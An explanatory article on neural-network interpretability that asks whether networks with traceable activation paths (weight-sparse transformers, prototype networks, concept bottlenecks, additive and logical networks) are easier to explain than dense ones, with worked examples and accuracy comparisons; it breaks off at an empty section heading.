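# Are networks with traceable activation paths easier to explain than dense deep networks?

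## Units, connections and paths through a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small, similar parts. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and computes another list of numbers as its output. Programmers choose how the parts are arranged, but nobody writes the rules that turn the input into the output. Instead, a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The trained network often works well, but a person can inspect every number in it and still not see why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why networks give the answers they do.

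Most interpretability research tries to explain networks that have already been trained. Another proposal is to design networks that are easier to follow. If each part had only a few connections and responded to one recognisable thing, a person might be able to trace an output back to the input that caused it. Researchers call a network interpretable by design when they choose its architecture or training so that people can read its computation directly. Whether such networks are easier to explain than ordinary ones depends a good deal on what counts as a path and what counts as an explanation.

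### Units, weights and layers

A network is made of small parts called units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Each weight belongs to one connection between two units and sets how strongly the signal passes along it. Units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In a dense network almost all weights are nonzero, so each unit connects to nearly every unit in the next layer.

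The simplest function for the last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit is on when its total is positive and off otherwise. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "activation pattern" for the record of which units are on for a given input. This pattern changes from one input to the next even though the weights stay the same.

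### What a path is, and how many there are

A path starts at one input, goes through exactly one unit in each hidden layer, and ends at the output. That is the definition which Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, use, and they call a path active when every unit on it is on. An activation path, then, is a chain of active units and nonzero weights from an input to an output. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is exactly this sum:

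output = sum over all active paths of (input value at the start of the path) × (product of the weights along the path)

An active unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, so expanding the network's output layer by layer gives a sum of products, each multiplying an input by the weights along one path. Any path through an inactive unit contributes zero.

Biases add terms that start partway through the network instead of at an input. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Unit A computes x₂ − x₁ and unit B computes x₁ + x₂ − 4. Unit C takes A's activation, subtracts B's and adds 2. The output is C's activation minus 1, and the network assigns an input to the positive class if the output is positive.

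When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, A is 3, B is 1, C is 4 and the output is 3. The path through A contributes +3 to the output, the path through B contributes −1 (including B's own bias), and the remaining biases contribute +1. If x₂ drops to 2, B's total falls to −1, so B switches off and its path contributes nothing. The output is then 2, with 1 coming through A and 1 from the remaining biases.

Even here there is a choice about what to tell the user. On the input (1, 4), the route through A counts for the positive class and the route through B counts against it. Lim and colleagues prefer to explain such an input by the route through A alone, because combining routes with opposite effects makes the explanation confusing. Their explanation is clearer, but it leaves out the contribution from B, which the network included in its sum.

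A network with three hidden units is simple enough to understand without a theory of paths, but the number of paths grows quickly as networks get larger. Lakshminarayanan and Singh count the paths to an output in a fully connected network by multiplying the number of inputs by the number of units in each hidden layer. For 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units each, that gives 100 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 100 million, paths to a single output.

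Suppose instead that every unit, including the output, has only three incoming connections. The output receives input from 3 units, each of those from 3 more, and so on for four steps back, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths. Together, these paths contain at most 39 hidden units and 120 weights, few enough to draw on a sheet of paper.

Many paths are inactive on any one input, but millions can remain active in a dense network. A common rough assumption, which *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) attributes to Balduzzi and colleagues, is that half the ReLU units in each layer are on for a typical input. On that assumption, and with all inputs nonzero, the dense network has 100 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 12.5 million active paths.

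| | Dense network | Three incoming connections per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 30,100 | 903 |
| Paths to one output | 100,000,000 | 81 |
| Active paths, with half the hidden units on | 12,500,000 | about 10 |

The sparse network has about 33 times fewer weights but more than a million times fewer paths, because the reduction multiplies at every layer. This is why people hope traceable networks will be easier to explain. The counts don't show whether the sparse network can do the same job, or whether a reader can make sense of its 81 paths.

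The path sum for the dense network is still a correct explanation, in a sense. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, point out that listing all of a network's parameters and operations always explains it completely. Their example is ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one picture, so the complete list would be too long for anyone to use.

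### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, and paths through them are less tidy. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so nothing has to pass through a layer to reach the next one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out one block of the model as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

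h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the block and h″ is the stream leaving it. After the last block, the stream equals the original token representations plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each of which is a short list of numbers. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. A head can therefore copy information from an earlier word to a later one.

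A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one set of weights, applies a function such as ReLU, then multiplies by a second set of weights and writes the result back into the stream. The function's outputs are the activations of the MLP neurons. These are usually the neurons people mean when they argue about whether a language model's neurons make sense.

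The exact path sum does not carry over unchanged to transformers. Many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, so a unit is no longer simply on or off. The attention shares also depend on the input, so the multiplier along a path changes from sentence to sentence. Researchers get around this by holding parts of the computation fixed. Barez and colleagues describe a tool called Circuit Tracer that first replaces the MLP layers with more readable substitutes, then fixes the attention pattern at its values for one prompt, and traces direct influences between parts while everything else is held constant. The result is a set of paths for that prompt and that substitute model.

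It is also unclear what should count as a unit in the residual stream. Rotating all its coordinates and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So in an ordinary transformer there is no special reason for coordinate 17 of the stream to stand for anything. MLP neurons differ because the activation function acts on each one separately, which makes individual neurons matter to the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis. They add that it only makes patterns more likely to line up with neurons, and that they often don't.

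### Three patterns in two units

A network with few connections can still be hard to explain, because one unit often stands for several things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names in one context and for dates or computer code in others. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated patterns is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the unit's activation must affect the model's behaviour for more than one of those patterns.

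One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. (A feature is a pattern or property of the input that the network represents.) Elhage and colleagues studied it in very small networks that squeeze a list of features through too few units and then try to recover the list. For three equally important and equally rare features in two units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

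- pattern 1 sets the two units to (1, 0)
- pattern 2 sets them to (−1/2, √3/2)
- pattern 3 sets them to (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a pattern back out, the network multiplies the current values of the two units by that pattern's own pair of numbers, adds the products, and applies ReLU. Suppose only pattern 1 is present. Its read-out is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The sums for patterns 2 and 3 are both −1/2, which ReLU turns into zero. The result is exactly right, and by symmetry the same is true when only pattern 2 or only pattern 3 is present.

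When patterns 1 and 2 occur together, the units hold the sum of the two pairs, (1/2, √3/2). The read-out is 1/2 for pattern 1 and −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2 for pattern 2. The patterns interfere with each other, so both come out at half strength. If all three patterns occur together, the pairs cancel to (0, 0), which is indistinguishable from an empty input.

| Patterns present | Values of the two units | Read-outs for patterns 1, 2 and 3 |
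|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 alone | (−1/2, √3/2) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the network instead has three units, one per pattern, each unit responds to its own pattern at full strength, regardless of the other units' activations. For example, patterns 1 and 2 together give (1, 1, 0).

Paths are easier to follow in the three-unit version, which has only three, each running from a pattern through its own unit to its own read-out. The two-unit version has 13, and some of them are misleading on their own. For example, pattern 2 reaches the read-out for pattern 3 through both units, with the first contributing +1/4 and the second −3/4. Someone who traced only the route through the first unit would conclude that pattern 2 helps to switch on the read-out for pattern 3, when that read-out stays at zero. Individual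 units are also unreliable as labels for patterns. A value of −1/2 on the first unit could mean pattern 2 or pattern 3, and only the second unit's value distinguishes them.

Superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has units, is useful when those patterns rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

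### Sparse weights and sparse activations

"Sparse" can refer to two different properties that are easy to confuse. A weight-sparse network has most of its weights fixed at zero, so each unit has few connections, and these are the same for every input. An activation-sparse network has few units active on any one input, however many connections it has, and the active units can be entirely different on the next input.

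In the dense example above, suppose that only five units in each hidden layer are on. That leaves 100 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 active paths, far fewer than 12.5 million. But the set changes whenever different units switch on, and it is still drawn from 100 million possible paths. The 81 paths of the weight-sparse network are fixed, so one can list them before seeing any input.

A network can have both sparse weights and sparse activations, to different degrees. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with as few as about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, and also limited nonzero activations to about 1 in 4. They class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense. Those models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but nearly all their weights are nonzero.

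### Circuits and ablation

People usually try to explain one behaviour of a network at a time, by looking for the part responsible. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour.

In a well-known example that Barez and colleagues retell, a model should continue the repeating tokens A B C A B with C. In a small transformer with two attention layers, one head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in the second layer matches that information, attends to C and promotes it as the next token. These two heads make up the circuit.

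The size of a circuit depends on what counts as a part. In that example, a whole attention head is one part, although it contains thousands of weights in a model of any size. Gao and colleagues count much smaller parts, so a single MLP neuron that reads one number from the residual stream and writes to one number makes three nodes and two edges. Circuit sizes from studies that count differently are not comparable.

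To check a circuit, researchers can ablate a unit, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what depends on it. In the small network of Lim and colleagues, setting A to zero on the input (1, 4) reduces the output from 3 to 0. This drop of 3 equals the contribution of the route through A.

The match is not guaranteed. On the input (2, 5), A and B are both 3, C is 2 and the output is 1. The route through A again contributes 3. But setting A to zero lowers C's total to −1, which switches C off. The output therefore falls to −1, a drop of 2 rather than 3. The result also depends on the replacement value. If A averaged 3 over the data, freezing it at its average would change nothing on either input, and A would look useless.

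Ablation can test whether a circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls a circuit sufficient if it still works when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary if the model fails without it.

### Four meanings of "easier to explain"

Researchers who report that one network is easier to explain than another have often measured quite different things.

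Size is the easiest property to measure. For each task, Gao and colleagues cut a model down to the smallest circuit that still reaches a set level of performance, then count the remaining connections. Comparing circuits at equal performance is important because a network that does less will naturally have less to explain. Even then, a small circuit could consist of parts that nobody can understand, and Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

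An explanation can also be easier to make faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the network computes. One test that Barez and colleagues propose is to compare the importance an explanation assigns to each part with the change in output from ablating that part. A short, pleasing explanation can fail this test badly. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that judging explanations by human approval alone favours simple ones, and so rewards persuasive systems over transparent ones.

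A short explanation may also hold for only some inputs. For the small network above, "the output is x₂ − x₁ + 1" is exactly true for the input (1, 2). For (1, 4), it gives 4 when the network gives 3, because B has switched on. Circuits have the same weakness on a larger scale, since researchers usually find them using examples of one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

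They instead ask when a given weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data. They delete the weight, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then test the rule on fresh text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should repair most of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply should repair little. A rule that applied everywhere would pass both checks but explain nothing, so they discard any rule that covers more than half of all positions. The test is demanding, but it establishes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does there.

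Last, an explanation might help a person predict the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define this as the probability that people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. This is probably closest to what most people mean by understanding, but it is expensive to measure because it requires human subjects. The result can also depend on who the subjects are, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa. A complete list of weights is perfectly faithful and holds on every input, but for all except very small networks it would do little to improve a person's predictions.

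## The case for networks whose paths can be followed, and how they are built

The idea that each unit should stand for one recognisable thing comes from psychology. In 1981 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of how people read printed words. Units in its first layer stand for strokes, such as a horizontal bar at the top of a letter. The next layer has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the last has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter English words. Units that fit together, such as "T in first position" and "TAKE", raise each other's activation, and units that conflict lower each other's. McClelland and Rumelhart set the strengths of these connections by hand.

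People identify a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own, and so does the model. The reason is easy to trace in the model. A half-visible letter activates the words that contain it, and those words send activation back to all their letters, including the half-visible one.

Psychologists call such a network localist, because each item has its own unit. In a distributed network, an item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Ten on-or-off units can represent only ten words if each word needs its own unit, but up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 words if each word is a pattern. Similar items can also have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others. McClelland and Rumelhart themselves became leading advocates of distributed networks later in the 1980s. The drawback of distributed networks is that an observer cannot tell from any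 single unit which item is present.

Mike Page defended the older approach in a 2000 article he called a localist manifesto. He argued that localist networks can also generalise, because an unfamiliar input partly activates the units of several similar items. He added that distributed networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and that their hidden units are hard to interpret. The two approaches overlap. In the 1981 model, the word TAKE has its own unit but is also a pattern over four letter units, and Page required only that some of a network's units stand for single items.

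Researchers can also sort distributed patterns into something more like localist ones after training. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.25% accuracy. They recorded the activations in two hidden layers for every training image and grouped similar recordings into 30 clusters for one layer and 15 for the next. Each image then has a short route, such as cluster 17 to cluster 7 to digit 0. Four routes, which match four ways of writing a zero, cover 97.3% of the zeros.

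These routes are much simpler than the activations behind them, but the network doesn't use them. Its next layer takes every activation as input, and the cluster numbers exist only in the researchers' description. People who explain trained networks and people who would rather build different ones disagree mainly about whether anyone should rely on such a description.

### The case against explaining a network afterwards

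In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand, instead of using a model that nobody can understand and a second model to explain it.

Part of her argument is about faithfulness. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, she writes, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the unreadable version. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it.

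Even if a simple model matched every output of the model it was meant to explain, the explanation could be wrong, because two models can reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data. A model that used race could therefore imitate a tool that used only age and criminal history quite well, and a defendant given that model as an explanation would be wrongly told that race was used to calculate the score.

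Other explanations are true but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

A readable model avoids all this because its explanation is its computation. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth. Her best-known example is a set of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

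- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- more than three prior offences

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On the same data, these rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. The long list of inputs also does harm by giving clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake.

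Rudin argues that a readable model of equal accuracy probably exists because of what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best. A finite dataset rarely singles out one model, and quite different methods often score about the same, which suggests that the set is large. A large and varied set probably contains a simple model. In her team's project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading the models, which helped them notice and fix errors in the data.

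One objection is that nearly all of these examples are tables. Each column of a criminal record or a credit file already means something to a person, so a short rule about columns is readable. A picture has no such columns, and nobody can write a sensible rule about the brightness of pixel 5,000. Text raises much the same difficulty. Rudin accepts most of this. She makes the claim about accuracy chiefly for structured data with meaningful features, and the Rashomon argument is a conjecture about which models exist, which does not show that anyone can find them. COMPAS is also a weak stand-in for a deep network. By her own account, it is unreadable mainly because its makers keep it secret, and it would probably count as interpretable if they published it.

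Her argument that explanations must be wrong is also slightly too strong. An explanation can give exactly the same outputs as a network and still be far shorter than a list of its weights, as the additive networks described below show. So a dense network can in principle have a short, faithful explanation, but finding out whether a given network has one requires examining it.

Researchers also disagree about how short an explanation must be. Rudin recommends sparse models, citing the finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) count the Linux source code as interpretable because each line is in terms a programmer understands, even though the whole would overwhelm any one developer. A very large network whose parts had clear meanings could therefore meet their standard, but to meet Rudin's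 it would also need to be small.

### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin points to ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which she helped design. The network classifies a photograph by comparing pieces of it with pieces of its training photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built it to tell apart 200 bird species.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the picture. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a list of the same length as a cell. For every prototype, one unit finds the closest cell in the grid and computes

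similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Each species then gets a score:

class score = sum over prototypes of (similarity × weight)

Training has three stages. Chen and colleagues first adjust the image network and the prototypes together, with penalties that draw each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species and away from those of other species. They then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so every prototype matches a real piece of a photograph. Finally, they readjust the weights, pushing those that link a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. The score for woodpecker then depends mostly on evidence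 that the bird is a woodpecker, and much less on evidence that it isn't a cardinal.

Chen and colleagues work through an example using a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The table gives the three prototypes they print for the correct species and the three for the closest competing species in the example, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| Species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
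| Red-bellied | 6.499 (head) | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | 4.392 (wing) | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

With all prototypes included, the red-bellied woodpecker scores 32.736 and the red-cockaded woodpecker 16.886. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The 15.85-point lead therefore makes the red-bellied woodpecker more than seven million times as probable as the red-cockaded.

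The three lines printed for the winner add up to 16.929 points, about half of its score. The rest comes from prototypes that the illustration omits. A full explanation of this answer would need at least ten lines for the winner and ten more for each rival the reader wants to rule out, but a birdwatcher could still check it.

A path in ProtoPNet runs from a region of the photograph to a prototype and from there to a species. The second step is a single multiplication, but the first passes through an entire ordinary image network, which has more than 100 layers in some versions, and nothing in the design makes that part easier to follow. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of such models, gives three reasons people call ProtoPNet interpretable anyway.

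The case for prototype networks is that the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the prediction depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. As *This looks like what?* (2025) presents it, the last reason is an assumption about what the dense part has learned. A picture of a wing doesn't show whether the wing's colour or its shape raised the score, so *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype to show which characteristics mattered.

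### Concept bottlenecks

ProtoPNet finds its own intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model uses steps that people have named beforehand. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the whole model as

prediction = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g turns it into a list of values for named concepts, and f computes the answer using only those values. The knee x-ray model uses ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade the severity of arthritis. The bird model uses 112, such as wing colour and beak shape, to choose among 200 species.

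Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, although the finished model no longer needs the labels. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately to predict them. In the sequential version, g comes first and f learns from its predictions, mistakes included. The joint version trains both at once and minimises

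error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

A large λ keeps the units close to their concept labels, while a small λ lets them depart from those labels if that improves the answer.

The main attraction is that a user can correct a step and see how the score changes. Suppose the score for a species is 3 × (black wings) + 2 × (hooked beak) − 4, and g gives 0.9 for black wings and 0.2 for a hooked beak. The score is 2.7 + 0.4 − 4 = −0.9, so the model rejects the species. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is hooked changes 0.2 to 1, and the score rises to 0.7. An ordinary network has no single number for the hooked beak that the birdwatcher could change.

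The path has two steps, input to concept and concept to answer, and how much of it people can follow varies. In the bird model, f is one layer of weights, so each concept's contribution to a species is a single product, as in the example. In the x-ray model, f is a small dense network of three layers, and its ten named inputs pass through unnamed hidden units before producing the grade. In both models, g is a large image network, so a person can see which concepts it predicted, such as a bone spur, but not why.

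### Additive networks

An additive network gives every input variable a separate path to the output. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, use the form

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Each f is a small neural network that receives only one variable, and β is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, a fixed function converts the score into a probability.

One version of these small networks has densely connected hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. That gives 64 × 64 × 32 = 131,072 paths from each variable to the output, too many for anyone to interpret one at a time. But all the paths from a variable start from its value, so their sum depends only on that value and can be plotted as a curve. A model with ten variables becomes ten curves. To explain a prediction, a person reads a value off each curve and adds them up. The curves reproduce the network's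 calculation exactly, so the explanation is both short and faithful. A network can therefore be traceable without sparse weights everywhere, as long as it keeps the variables separate.

Real data often contain sudden jumps, and Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks smooth them over. They therefore also used a different unit, which computes f(eʷ × (x − b)), where w and b are its weight and bias. Because the weight is an exponent, a moderate value of w produces a very steep slope. In a model of deaths in intensive care, these units produced much more jagged curves than ReLU units did, but the two models were about equally accurate, so a jump in a curve does not necessarily reflect a medical fact. Agarwal and colleagues train several networks and draw all their curves on one plot to show where they differ.

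The restriction has a cost that a little algebra makes plain. In any additive model of two on-or-off inputs,

score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(0,1) + score(1,0)

because both sides equal 2β + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). Now suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one input is on. Both scores on the right should be positive and both on the left negative, which is impossible. However large the small networks are, the model cannot learn that the effect of one variable depends on another.

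### Logical neural networks

A different way to give units a meaning is to make each one part of a logical formula. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, a paper from IBM, assign one unit to each basic statement, such as "Ann smokes", and one to each AND, OR, NOT and IF–THEN in the formulas that connect the statements. Activations are degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The main connectives are

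AND: f(β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

OR: f(1 − β + Σ wᵢxᵢ)

IF x THEN y: f(1 − β + wₓ(1 − x) + w_y y)

where f replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. With β and all weights equal to 1, an AND unit whose inputs are 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An OR unit with inputs 0.3 and 0.4 also gives 0.7. Lowering the weight on an input makes it matter less to the result.

Every unit carries two numbers, a lower and an upper bound on how true its statement is. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean nothing is known, and a lower bound above the upper one indicates a contradiction. The network tightens these bounds in repeated passes, upward from statements to formulas and downward from formulas to statements. Suppose the rule "if it rained, the street is wet" is at least 0.9 true, and "it rained" is at least 0.8 true. The downward pass then gives "the street is wet" a lower bound of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1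 = 0.7. If the street is known to be dry, the same rule gives "it rained" an upper bound of 0.1. A path in this network is therefore a chain of inferences, which a person can check as they would a proof. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) later gave an inference method for these networks that is provably sound and complete, meaning it derives everything that follows from the formulas and nothing else.

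If training could change the weights freely, a unit labelled AND might end up computing something else. Riegel and colleagues note that this can happen in an earlier design that started from logical rules. They prevent it by restricting the weights, or by reshaping the activation function, so that inputs that are clearly true or false always give the same answer as classical logic. Training can still change how far the network relies on a rule. In a small test about smoking and friendship, the data contained exceptions to the rule that smokers get cancer, and training lowered that rule's bound to 0.57, so anyone inspecting the network can see which rule conflicted with the data.

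A network's connections can be hard to interpret even when its units are easy to interpret. Wang (2021), in *A Logical Neural Network Structure With More Direct Mapping From Logical Relations*, considers two rules, "A and B lead to D" and "A and C lead to E". With simple links from causes to effects, A and B together would also activate E. Wang adds links that act on other links, so that B blocks the connection from A to E, and the rules can then be read from the diagram. The design resembles the 1981 reading model, with one unit per thing and connections that excite or inhibit.

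All of these designs need inputs that are already statements, such as a table of facts. Another network would first have to turn a photograph into facts. Some simple ideas are also awkward to express in logic. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) uses a dataset about a balance scale, which tips to the side where weight times distance is greater. The paper treats this rule as a limit on what such a network can discover, because it has no easily readable form in ANDs and ORs.

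### Networks that choose a path for each input

The remaining design makes an ordinary image network use different parts for different pictures. Image networks consist largely of filters, small grids of weights that slide over the picture and respond to a local pattern. Normally every filter runs on every picture. In *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) give almost every layer a small controller that switches its filters on or off before they run.

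The controller averages each channel of the layer's input over the whole picture, which gives a short list of numbers s. It then computes

z = 1 where W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · s) > 0, and 0 elsewhere

with one entry of z for each filter. W₁ and W₂ are the controller's own weights. Filters with a 0 do nothing for that picture. The path is the list of filters that were on in each layer.

Three additions to the training objective shape these paths. The first rewards the network when a simple classifier can guess the picture's category from which filters are selected. The second pushes each filter to respond only when the controller selects it, and the third limits how many filters are on. The first is essential. In a 56-layer network trained on small photographs, Li and colleagues found that with the limit alone, only 0.24% of filters were on for some pictures and off for others. With all three additions,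 30% were, while 35% were never on and 34% were always on.

The paths partly reveal the order in which a network sorts pictures. In one network, pictures of animals and of manufactured objects share a path until the seventh layer, and breeds of dog separate only after the ninth. When Li and colleagues covered the wheels in a picture of a car, three filters in the twelfth layer switched off. One of those filters also switched off when they covered the wheels of a bicycle or motorcycle.

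Training rewards the network for sending pictures from different categories along different paths, so it is less impressive that it does so. The paths are also coarser than those in the other designs, because choosing filters makes the activations sparse but leaves the weights dense. Each active filter still takes input from every active filter in the previous layer. The controller is also a small dense network, and its choices come with no explanation.

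### What these designs cost in accuracy

The table compares each readable network with an ordinary one, using the designers' first published figures, from 2018 to 2020. The tasks and test conditions differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Design | Task and measure | Readable | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, built on VGG-19 | Bird species, accuracy | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet, built on ResNet-152 | Bird species, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.5% |
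| Concept bottleneck, joint | Bird species, accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | Knee x-rays, error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Additive network | Deaths in intensive care, score out of 1 | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Additive network | California house prices, error (lower is better) | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| Filter selection in VGG-16 | 1,000 image categories, accuracy | 71.51% | 71.59% |
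| Filter selection in ResNet-18 | 1,000 image categories, accuracy | 67.62% | 69.76% |

Logical neural networks are missing because Riegel and colleagues mainly tested reasoning. Their network answered 14 standard queries about a university database correctly and completely. It also proved all 25 of the common-sense reasoning problems they could use from a set of 937. The other 912 needed logical features that the network did not support.

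These results support Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable. Two of the readable networks beat their ordinary counterparts, and two more come within about a tenth of a percentage point. However, the results don't fit the division between tables and images. The house-price data is a table with meaningful columns, yet the additive network's error on it is 14% higher than the dense network's. Location is a likely reason, because a house's value depends on latitude and longitude together, and an additive model has to treat them separately. Adding a column for distance to the coast, the kind of reworking of data that Rudin recommends, might recover much of the loss.

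Designers can often recover accuracy by accepting a longer or looser explanation. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on birds to 84.8% by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets, but each species then had 30 prototypes instead of ten. The joint bottleneck did well on birds because its λ was only 0.01, which gives the concepts little weight in training. The independent and sequential versions, which train the two stages separately, reached about 76%. The low weight doesn't seem to have hurt concept prediction on birds, where the joint model was slightly more accurate than the other two, though it was slightly less accurate on the x-rays.

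Results from 2025 and 2026 agree with the earlier ones for tables but are less encouraging for concepts. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) tested networks whose units learn to act as one of the 16 possible two-input logic gates, a design related to IBM's. On census records they scored 84.8%, against 84.9% for a dense network. On a smaller breast cancer dataset, one of them scored highest of the three models, at 78.6%. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still reports that additive networks have an advantage over the older readable methods, regression and shallow decision trees.

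Concept bottlenecks depend heavily on the list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested them on artificial pictures of robots, where the researchers knew exactly which features decided the answer. Correcting a model's concepts usually made it more accurate, but could make it less accurate when an automated method had chosen the list. One list left out the shape of the robots' feet. Three newer designs let extra information from the picture pass alongside the named concepts. This could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but it leaves part of the path unnamed. Even after the researchers corrected every concept on that list, none of the three did better than an ordinary network.

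## What theory says about packing features and finding explanations

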